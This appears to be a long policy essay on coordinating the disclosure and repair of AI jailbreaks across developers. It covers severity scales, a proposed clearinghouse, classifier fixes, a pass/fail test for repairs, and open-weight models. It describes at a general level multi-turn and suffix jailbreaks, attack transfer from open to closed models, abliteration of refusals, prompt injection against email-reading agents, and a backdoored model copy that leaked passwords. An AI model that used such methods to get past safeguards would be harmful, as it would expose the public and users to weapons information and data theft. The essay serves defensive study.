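After the suspension, Anthropic argued that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had no agreed way to decide when to act. It began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November 2026 the FMF published version 1.0 of a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The FMF is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

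The framework covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has four scores, each from 0 to 3:

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model is about as capable in cyberattacks as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
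| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person must guide the model | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or specialised equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure how much harm the jailbreak could do, and the others measure how likely someone is to find and use it. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits the effect of the other scores. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the purpose is to help organisations identify the most serious jailbreaks and fix those first.

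A jailbreak's capability gain depends on when it is used. Anthropic's draft gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, this would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains nothing from it.

Anthropic says weaker models could do the same work as the Fable 5 jailbreak, so by its account the jailbreak would probably score zero too. Anthropic is at the centre of a dispute over that jailbreak, and it helped write a scale on which its own case looks minor. Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools is still sensible, but someone other than the affected developer should do the scoring.

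#### From a score to a date

Developers that disagree about severity will struggle to agree on an embargo. For example, the student's prompt might get detailed instructions from one company's model and vague ones from another's. The first company rates the problem as critical and wants six weeks to build a classifier. The second rates it as trivial, plans no change and wants to close the case within a week. Under CERT/CC's rule, the one-week embargo would take effect first, and the second company could refuse to extend it.

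Even on a common scale, a fair scorer might rate the same attack differently for each company, since the jailbreaks in verse worked far better on DeepSeek's models than on Anthropic's. But the companies would be arguing about facts they could test, such as what the model revealed and how much skill the attack needed. A coordinator could then base the embargo on the highest score among the affected models and explain to the other developers why it was asking them to wait.

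In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that a trusted finder keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the maximum. An embargo therefore lowers the rating, and a leak raises it at once. If companies used the lower rating to decide how fast to work, secrecy would become a reason for delay. They would do better to plan for the score the jailbreak would have after a leak.

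None of the FMF's four scores counts how many developers have the problem. 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that collects reports of AI flaws, uses a different score that does:

score = 10 × (0.25*v* + 0.15*m* + 0.3*r* + 0.3*f*)

Here *v* is the share of tested vendors affected, and *m* is the share of tested models affected. *r* is the share of test subjects to which an attacker can adapt the jailbreak, and *f* is the average fidelity of the answers, as a fraction. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects and has a fidelity of 80% scores 6.95 out of 10. The share of vendors has more weight than the share of models because success against several companies suggests a more general weakness.

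A coordinator could use 0DIN's scale to help decide whether a report needs a multi-party case, and the FMF's scale to help decide how urgent the case is. A jailbreak that affects every vendor could still be trivial if it only reproduces information that anyone can find with a search engine.

### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over most of this work. The student would prove her identity and submit her jailbreak once. Specialists would grade it on a scale drawn up with the developers. The organisation would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for the developers to make a fix. It would also help developers share defences, for instance by storing examples for training classifiers.

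When the embargo ended, the student could publish under her own name and collect a bounty from a fund that the developers paid into. The clearinghouse would publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. CERT/CC already does part of this work. The clearinghouse would mainly add payment, specialist grading and a record of how quickly each developer fixes jailbreaks.

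The statistics might be the hardest part for developers to accept. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting its models' risks because the records could later help someone prove negligence. A clearinghouse would create an independent record of the day each developer learned of a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits already leads companies to ignore reports. As evidence that companies worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's testimony for a bill to limit it, though OpenAI later withdrew its support. The testimony doesn't show that any company ignored a report for that reason. The concern is still realistic, and a voluntary clearinghouse couldn't make a developer join if fear of lawsuits kept it out.

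Competition law seems a smaller obstacle. Competing software companies have agreed on disclosure dates through CERT/CC for decades, and the FMF set up its sharing even though it had to take antitrust rules into account. Rival companies that agree on when to act may still attract a regulator's attention, so a clearinghouse could limit discussion to the flaw, the fix and the date, and leave out prices and product plans.

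If developers paid for the clearinghouse, they might press it to grade their own models leniently. A government could pay instead, but companies might then be slower to share after what happened to Fable 5. The clearinghouse would also need enough staff. CERT/CC sometimes declines valid reports for lack of time, and jailbreaks may far outnumber the cases it usually handles. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. Nobody could run a separate embargo for each, so the clearinghouse would have to group jailbreaks that one change could stop and reserve embargoes for the most serious.

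The greatest danger is probably the collection itself, which would contain working attacks on many companies' models and perhaps the weapon instructions those attacks produced. A thief who copied it could use the attacks against every developer that had not finished its fix. The danger would continue after an embargo ended, because training examples would need to stay in the collection. The organisation could delete harmful answers after grading them and give each developer only the prompts that worked on its own models. But developers could then learn less from attacks on their competitors' models, and that learning is one of the reasons for building a shared collection.

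Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan to notify governments at the same time as developers also looks riskier after the Fable 5 suspension. A developer might learn of a jailbreak and lose access to its market in the same week, before anyone had checked how serious the jailbreak was. Finders also have reason to be cautious, because an identity check would reveal their names to an organisation funded by companies whose usage rules they may have broken. Without a firm safe harbour, some would keep posting jailbreaks anonymously on social media.

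Developers could make one of the proposed changes, letting people who report jailbreaks tell other affected companies, without waiting for a clearinghouse. Anthropic already allows this for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. If Anthropic and OpenAI added the same permission to their other bounty agreements, the student could sign with both companies and still take her prompt to CERT/CC.

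## Can developers of closed models be ready by the same date?

Suppose the student takes her prompt to CERT/CC, and all five companies accept a 45-day embargo. She will publish her method on day 45, so each company needs a fix by then. Alder could test its repair by opening the finder's image file in the corrected viewer, but a model has no faulty lines of code to correct. A model that refuses the student's exact prompt may still be vulnerable, because anyone who reads her paper can write another prompt using the same method. The companies need a substitute for a patch and a way to tell whether it works.

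### What can stand in for a patch

The developer of a closed model has several options and can combine them. The times below for text filters, further training and account limits are rough estimates, because developers rarely publish dates for them.

| Measure | Time to deploy | Cost to legitimate users | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter that blocks certain patterns in requests or answers | Hours | Few wrong refusals if the pattern is narrow | The reported prompt and similar wordings |
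| Classifier that screens requests, answers or both | Days to weeks for an update, longer to build one | Some wrong refusals | Often a whole method |
| Further training of the model itself | Weeks or months | The model may become too cautious about related subjects | Sometimes a whole method |
| Change to the interface | A day to a few months | No wrong refusals, but users may lose a feature | Every attack that needs the feature |
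| Limits on accounts or tools | Minutes to hours | Some honest users lose access | A particular user or capability, whatever the method |

The fastest fixes on record are to products built around a model. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. By combining them with an attack that hijacked the agent, CAISI could take over a session about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company fixed the flaws within one business day. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI took four days to fix another agent flaw, AgentForger, in June 2026. The security company Aurascape announced that OpenAI had patched a third within two weeks. Engineers can usually fix such flaws by correcting ordinary code, so these cases are a poor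 guide to how long the student's jailbreak would take to fix.

The repair of Claude Fable 5 is a closer comparison. Anthropic trained its new classifier and had CAISI test it in the 18 days between the government's order and the end of the controls. That may be close to the fastest a developer can manage, because Anthropic already had classifiers and was earning nothing from its newest model until the dispute ended. Anthropic says it had also moved staff before the launch to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

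A developer can also make a classifier stricter without retraining it. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A wider margin stops more jailbreaks but annoys more users. For Fable 5, Anthropic used a wider margin than for its earlier models, and it blocked a large fraction of low-risk security work. To soften the effect, Anthropic sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A developer that is behind schedule on day 44 could widen its margin for a few weeks, then narrow it once it has a better classifier.

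A developer may need time to find out which kind of fix a reported weakness needs. Between May and August 2025, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI tested again after each round of changes. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing the product, to some by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training classifiers further.

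Sometimes no small change will stop an attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations so that the company's classifiers missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, but doesn't say how long this took. A developer that discovers on day 20 that it needs a new design probably won't have one by day 45.

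### Evidence that quick fixes work

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole jailbreaking method after seeing one example of it. The researchers gave a language model one successful example of each of six known methods, and it wrote up to 1,000 imitations per method, aimed at other harmful requests. They then used the imitations, along with harmless requests, to update a model's defences in five ways.

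Retraining a classifier that screened requests worked best. Averaged over three models, it cut the success rate of new attacks by a factor of more than 240 when they used the same methods, and by more than 15 when they used modified versions the classifier had not seen. Text filters also did well against the original methods but lost more of their effect against the modified ones. About 1.3% of all the test attacks got past the retrained classifier with the imitations, compared with about 12% without them.

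These results suggest that the student's one prompt could be enough to work from. But the researchers chose the modified attacks in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the updated classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the defence worked might design around it. They also warn against relying on quick repairs where a single harmful answer could do great damage, as one about chemical weapons could. An embargo helps because the developer gets its example before the attackers do.

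Later work on classifiers gives a better idea of what a large developer can achieve. *Constitutional Classifiers*, which Anthropic published in January 2025, describes a system trained on examples that a model generates from written rules about what to allow and forbid. According to the paper, the developer can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples. The system refused 0.38% of real requests.

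*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's improved classifier. Attackers had beaten the old one by scattering a harmful request through innocent text, or by getting the model to answer in coded language. The new classifier therefore reads each answer together with the request that produced it. A check that uses very little compute screens every conversation first and passes about 5.5% of them to the full classifier, so Anthropic estimates that the whole system increases compute by only about 1%.

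In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. On a service that handles 10 million requests a day, that would be 5,000 refusals instead of 38,000. The new design explains only part of this drop, because the researchers' rebuilt version of the old system refused just 0.073% of requests.

Testers then made about 198,000 attempts, over about 1,700 hours, to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight.

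This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the previous version. Testers found five serious weaknesses in that version in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found between one and two in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is about what we would expect if the new version were no better. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks in the previous version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

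### What happens when attackers adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of them. The defences' designers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, because they had tested against fixed lists of old attacks or with general tools not adjusted to the defence. Two of the defences, for example, let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but above 95% of the attacks that the researchers had adapted.

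The researchers gave themselves a lot of computing power and tested each defence separately. A commercial developer uses several layers of defence at once and can ban an account that keeps triggering them. But in a contest the researchers organised, more than 500 people used ordinary persuasion and trial and error, and they beat the defences in every scenario.

Well-funded developers have had similar trouble. The think tank CNAS reports in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that in April 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. AISI also got past Fable 5's safeguards, within hours for a single exchange and within days for longer automated tasks.

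AISI's testers are unusually skilled, and they often have help that a criminal would not. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI exempted them from account bans and let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models.

Both findings can be true. Peng's team showed that a classifier can learn an attack method from one example, and Nasr's team showed that a defence can pass a fixed test and still fail against a determined attacker. After day 45, the student's readers will include determined attackers, who will know her method and can keep changing it until something works.

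### Why some companies would be ready before others

The five companies would start with models that differ widely in how well they resist attacks. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report for the technology company Cisco, compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker responds to a refusal by rephrasing the request or building up to it gradually. According to CFO Dive, single prompts succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks between 8% and 88%.

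The figures for six of the models come from SiliconANGLE (2026) and Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

| Model | Single-prompt success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
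| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | About 8% |

The models' ranking depends on the test. Amazon's model was among the weaker ones against single prompts but the strongest of the 15 against persistent attackers. Results also depend on a model's settings. When Conley and Chang turned on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, its multi-turn figure fell by about half. A company could therefore be ready in one mode of a product but not in another.

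Cisco's comparison does not measure how quickly a developer can fix a weakness. The company with the worst score might only need to change a default setting, while the company with the best score might need months to remove a single weakness. The scores also cover many kinds of harmful content. Single-prompt attacks succeeded most often at producing hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so a model's average score may be a poor guide to how it handles requests about chemical weapons.

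Even within one kind of test, an average can hide large differences between attacks. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make unauthorized payments. In the middle levels of the test, attacks using forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-message attempts and 112 times in 2,183 attempts with several messages. For the other kinds of attack, the extra messages made little difference. To learn how much work each company has to do, a coordinator should try the student's method on each company's model.

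Developers also start with different safeguards and staff. Anthropic can add examples to its existing weapons classifier, but a company without one must build it, connect it to its servers and test it on enough harmless traffic to set a sensible threshold. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic also began setting up a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports.

Access to good test cases may be the hardest advantage to copy. Anthropic gave government testers unprotected versions of its models, live classifier scores and details of its safeguards, and the teams were in touch daily at critical times. OpenAI has automated some of its search for attacks (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). A developer with neither arrangement would have little besides the student's prompt to work from.

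Some companies may also choose not to be ready. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers before release and knows people at others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers still dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't promise to act on any particular report.

### Is it enough to update the servers?

Closed models suit a common date better than most software in one respect. A developer can protect everyone using a model on its own servers at once, without releasing code that would reveal the flaw. Models on other companies' servers may take longer. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services, it could promise only to do the same "as quickly as possible" on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

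The developer can also keep working after publication. Anthropic says its safeguards plan includes slower, more powerful classifiers that search past conversations for jailbreak attempts. If readers of the student's paper find a new variation, the company might notice and block it within a day or two. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms how serious they are. On this view, a company that can respond quickly is ready on day 45, even if its first fix is incomplete, as Log4j's was.

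That is a reasonable standard for a jailbreak that produces insults or simple malware, but it is too weak for the student's jailbreak, because one person who gets a complete recipe before the company reacts can keep it forever. If the companies have blocked only her wording, the paper will be about as dangerous on day 45 as it would have been on day 1, and waiting another month won't help unless somebody uses the time to build a broader fix. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this by letting assessors raise the rating of a jailbreak that exploits something fundamental and would take a long time to patch.

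For such a jailbreak, the student could publish the finding and hold back the details that make it easy to repeat, as AISI did in February 2026. But she can't tell whether this is necessary without knowing what each company's fix blocks.

### A test for "fixed"

The companies could agree at the start on a test that a repaired model must pass, and ask an outside body such as AISI or CAISI to run it. In a recent precedent, CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, and the Miami Herald reports that CAISI approved the new ones before the government lifted its controls. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but that description doesn't give other developers a figure to meet.

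Cisco's researchers propose that organisations that buy or deploy models hold back a new version if it does more than three percentage points worse against the most successful kinds of attack. They also propose that a person review any model whose single-prompt and multi-turn scores differ by more than 15 points. These rules would catch sudden changes, but a model that had always failed both tests equally badly could pass. CNAS's proposal is closer to what an embargo needs, because it would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, along with variants of it, and try them on models from across the industry.

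To test repairs against the student's prompt, AISI might write 400 variations on her method. It would give 100 to the companies, which could use them to train their classifiers, and keep the other 300 secret. The companies would agree that a repaired model may fail on at most 2% of all such variations.

They also have to agree on what counts as a failure. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, points out that measured success depends on the number of turns, the strategies tried and the judge who scores the answers. Retries matter because an attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. So AISI tries each variation ten times, in conversations of up to five messages, and uses the same judge for every company. It counts even one useful answer in the ten tries as a failure.

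An answer is useful if it has at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, the standard that Cunningham's team used. Some jailbreaks get an answer but make the model worse at the subject. When the team asked Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one disguised attack and to 32% under another. Counting every answer as a failure would exaggerate the danger of such attacks.

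A model passes if it fails on no more than one of 300 secret variations. This limit is stricter than 2% of 300, which is six, because a model can do better by chance on a small sample. A model with a true failure rate of 2% would pass only about 1.7% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the true rate is lower. If AISI allowed two failures, such a model would pass about 6% of the time.

Suppose three of the companies get these results:

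| Company | New wordings (100) | New weapon questions (100) | Other languages (100) | Total failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (0.3%) | Pass |
| B | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 (3%) | Not yet |
| C | 4 | 61 | 55 | 120 (40%) | Not yet |

Company C has added a text filter that recognises the student's wording and little else. Company B has a good classifier that needs more examples in other languages, which it might add in a few days. An overall score would show that B is closer to being ready than C, but B needs the separate columns to see what to fix.

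A company could pass this test by making its model refuse all chemistry questions. To prevent that, AISI also sends each model 20,000 ordinary chemistry questions before and after the repair. The companies accept up to 20 additional wrong refusals, an increase of 0.1 percentage points. Company A's model wrongly refuses 12 more questions after the repair, so it passes this part too.

A set of 300 secret variations is still a fixed list, and Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading such lists can be. AISI's testers should therefore also spend a set time, perhaps 40 hours, trying to get past each repaired model's safeguards. They should know the student's method in full and be free to adjust their attempts after each refusal. If they succeed, some of her readers probably would too.

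The test has to happen early enough for developers to try again if they fail. If AISI runs it on day 35, B and C have ten days. The second test needs new variations of the attack, because engineers could otherwise block only the ones they failed to stop the first time. If C is still not ready on day 45, it can widen its safety margin, restrict the model to verified users or, at worst, withdraw it for a while. The student can also leave more out of her paper.

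Not every developer would accept the tester. DeepSeek might not want an American or British government body probing its safeguards, and an American company might object to a Chinese one. An independent laboratory could run the same test for all of them. Whoever runs the test, the companies should agree on the 2% limit when they accept the embargo, because a company that has just scored 3% will have a reason to argue for 5%.

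## Can developers of open-weight models take part in an embargo?

All five companies in the student's case can repair their models on their own servers. Suppose her chemical-weapon prompt also works on downloadable models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral AI. Their developers could publish repaired versions on day 45, but that wouldn't fix the copies people had already downloaded. Whether CERT/CC should tell these developers depends first on what keeping the prompt secret would protect.

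### Who benefits from the secret?

A jailbreak gets a model to give an answer it would otherwise refuse to give. With a closed model, the user has to get past safeguards that the developer controls. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can remove its safeguards instead.

Abliteration is a common method of removing a model's refusals, which depend largely on one pattern in the numbers it computes internally. An attacker estimates the pattern by comparing how the model processes harmful and harmless requests, then edits the parameters to suppress it. Free tools automate this edit, according to *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 with their predecessors, and the answer in its full title is "Not Uniformly".

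Some researchers have built safeguards to withstand an attacker who retrains the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that these safeguards leave the harmful knowledge in the model, where simpler attacks such as abliteration can still reach it. They propose a training method that makes abliteration less successful.

Most people could not make such changes to a large model themselves. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Even unaltered models often fail against familiar attacks. In an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, persistent attackers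 succeeded more than 90% of the time against Mistral Large-2, according to Help Net Security.

Safeguards on open-weight models still stop accidental and casual misuse, so Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, slightly overstated their weakness when he called them "effectively meaningless" in the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. But a person determined enough to use the student's prompt could also find a model with its safeguards removed. Keeping the prompt secret for 45 days would therefore do very little to protect the downloadable models themselves.

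A model would be safer if developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of it altogether, since neither a jailbreak nor an edit can bring out what the model never learned. Tse and colleagues consider filtering the training data one of the most durable defences available. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the evidence for this. Two models can give identical answers and still respond differently to further training, depending on how their parameters are arranged. The researchers say they rearranged the parameters of an unfiltered model, using few resources, and reproduced the apparent resistance of a filtered one. The dispute is about how quickly an attacker can teach a filtered model what is missing, so the model might still have no useful answer to the student's prompt.

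Attacks on the model's own user are different, because that user wants the defences to work.

| Attack | Victim | What secrecy protects on downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak for weapon instructions | The public | Very little |
| Prompt injection | The person or company using the model | Users, while the developer prepares a filter or advice |
| Extraction of private training text | People whose data the model learned | Little if the attacker has the same parameters; more if a company has trained its own copy and keeps it on a server |
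| Extraction of parameters | Nobody | Nothing, because the parameters are already public |
| Flaw in serving software | Whoever runs the model | As much as for any other software flaw |

Companies that use open-weight models need warning of prompt injection attacks. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues beat most of the published defences they tested, so a company that lets an open-weight model read its email can't rely on the model to ignore hidden instructions. If the company were warned of an attack, it could at least require a person to approve any message the model sends.

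Flaws in the surrounding software can be just as serious. In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. According to Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders' hands* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two ways of running code in the site's data-processing system. If a finder had privately reported those weaknesses first, Hugging Face could have fixed them as Alder fixed its photo viewer.

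An embargo would be a mistake when the problem is a malicious copy of a model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how the company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor, a behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the researchers used the altered model as a coding assistant, the trigger made it leak a project's passwords and keys. If a criminal published such a copy, Alibaba would have nothing to fix, and users would need to know immediately which file to delete.

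### What can an open developer have ready?

Suppose a finder discovers a prompt injection that makes a downloaded coding model send its user's passwords to a stranger. The developer can train a new version, build a separate filter that screens what the model reads, and advise users on precautions, such as keeping passwords where the model can't access them.

The filter and the advice will probably be ready before a retrained model. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA warned in October 2026 guidance that retraining and redistributing a model may lag behind new threats. They advise companies to keep controls they can update quickly, including filters, access restrictions and human oversight. A filter is useless against misuse because anyone running the model can switch it off, but here the user has no reason to do so.

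Tse and colleagues note that updates to open-weight models work only if the people who build on the models choose to adopt them. Adopting a fix can take more work than replacing a file. A hospital that had trained its copy on thousands of its own letters, for example, would have to repeat that training on the repaired version and test the result. The retraining could also weaken the repair, because training on even harmless material can erode a model's safeguards. Makers of other models derived from the same original would face the same work, much as each vendor had to replace its own copy of Log4j.

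Some open-weight developers also run their models on their own servers, as DeepSeek does for its chatbot. They can protect the users of those services by day 45 as easily as OpenAI can. Other companies that host the model could install the filter too, if someone told them in time.

An open developer should normally not publish its fix before the agreed hour, because attackers can closely study either a downloadable filter or a new set of parameters. An early release could help them attack other vendors' unpatched models, just as OpenBSD's early patch for KRACK risked revealing the flaw before other vendors had fixed it. The open developer's users therefore wait longest for the fix and then have to install it themselves. A finder could help them by withholding the technical details for a few weeks after the fixes appear, as Google Project Zero does for 30 days.

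A warning is most useful before a developer releases the model. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, then opened wider access through its servers, and published the parameters only after it had completed its safety evaluations. If a finder had reported a flaw during those evaluations, Z.AI could have repaired the model before anyone downloaded it, rather than leaving flawed copies in circulation that it could never change. A coordinator should therefore ask each open developer whether it is about to release a model, which it can do without revealing anything about the flaw, and send the report early if so.

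### Attacks worked out on open models

Open developers may also know about attacks that closed developers need to defend against. An attacker can run millions of trials on a downloaded model without anyone watching, then try the successful prompts on a closed one. Bengio and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that open-weight models may help malicious actors find flaws in similar closed models. Such flaws are harder to find by attacking the closed model directly, because its developer can monitor and control access.

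The best-known demonstration is the 2023 suffix attack. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that attack's results as background. For newer models, the table uses tests from *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), whose attack learns by trial and error, and from *TAO-Attack* (2026), which improves on the suffix method.

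| Attack | Open model used to develop it | Closed model tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attack, results from 2023 | Vicuna and Guanaco | GPT-3.5 | Over 85% |
| Suffix attack, results from 2023 | Vicuna and Guanaco | GPT-4 and Claude 1 | Over 45% |
| Suffix attack, results from 2026 | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 2.0% |
| Suffix attack, results from 2026 | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7% |
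| Attention-guided attack, 2026 | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 64.0% |
| Attention-guided attack, 2026 | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% |
| TAO-Attack, 2026 | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% |

The original suffix attack now rarely transfers to these closed models, but a newer method developed on one small open model succeeded more than half the time. TAO-Attack succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, though this is less alarming because that model is old and the method had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models.

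*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that jailbreaks do not transfer reliably to proprietary models. A suffix works partly by drawing a model's attention away from the harmful words. When the researchers used a suffix on a different model, the suffix's importance fell from 63% to 35%. But they studied the suffix attack and another older method, PAIR, which succeeded only 19% to 27% of the time in the tests with Qwen3-8B. Their explanation may not apply to attacks that persuade a model in ordinary language.

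How well an attack transfers also depends on the target. *JailBound* (2026) reports that prompts developed on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 56.5% of the time on a larger Qwen model and 41.2% on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, with Gemini models in between. Two of the tested models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025, so their results are weak evidence about newer systems with separate classifiers.

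The best open model for developing attacks on a closed model may be one from the same company. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) developed attacks on open models that work with images and text, then tested them on closed ones. Its pairs included Alibaba's open Qwen2-VL-7B with its closed Qwen-VL-Max, and an open GLM model with its closed counterpart. Attacks transferred better between the chosen pairs than between random pairs. Other pairs in the set may account for part of this advantage, but models from one company plausibly share weaknesses.

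If a finder develops an attack on Qwen and reports it only to Alibaba, OpenAI may never hear of it. A developer of open-weight models that receives such a report should ask whether the finder has tried the attack on closed models. If the attack also works on them, the developer should report it to a coordinator before publishing a fix.

### Which developers would CERT/CC have to tell?

At least ten developers have released capable open-weight models, but there is no agreed count, partly because nobody has settled how capable a model must be to qualify.

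| Developer | Base | Open models | Did CERT/CC list it in VU#667211? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | No |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | No |
| Z.AI | China | GLM | No |
| Google | United States | Gemma | Yes, for Gemini |
| Meta | United States | Llama | Yes |
| NVIDIA | United States | Nemotron | No |
| Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit | United States | Olmo | No |
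| Mistral AI | France | Mistral | Yes |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Falcon | No |

Including smaller companies and university groups, the total is probably between 15 and 30, though this is a rough guess that leaves out the many people who publish altered versions of these models. CERT/CC listed only four of the ten in its 2025 case, and only Google and Meta belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The models also vary in importance. According to CBS News, Moonshot says its Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed models in certain areas.

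#### The case for leaving them out

Four of the ten are Chinese, and under China's two-day reporting rule the government could learn of a flaw early in the embargo. It is unclear whether the rule covers jailbreaks. DeepSeek told CERT/CC that it did not consider one jailbreak an architectural vulnerability, and a company with that view may conclude it has nothing to report. The rule is more likely to apply to a flaw in software a company supplies.

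Commercial and political rivalry could also make companies reluctant to share. The European bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. If Anthropic gave a working jailbreak to the makers of those models, it would be showing competitors how to attack Anthropic's own models. Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* cites reports that the US government was considering a wide ban on Chinese open models. A Chinese developer might fear that officials would use any flaw it admitted as grounds for a ban.

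Each extra developer could also leak the attack, and in the student's case, including open-weight developers would bring little benefit. Her prompt could help an attacker get weapon instructions from closed models, but keeping it secret would hardly protect the open ones. The risk of a leak for so little benefit is a better reason to exclude a developer than its nationality, and it applies equally to Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

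#### The case for telling them

When an attack harms a model's users, an embargo that excludes the developer also leaves out those users. For example, a prompt injection that works on Chinese coding models could expose Revolut's engineers in Europe. Cybernews reports that nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies told the consultancy Capgemini they planned to use more of the cheaper open-weight models over the next year.

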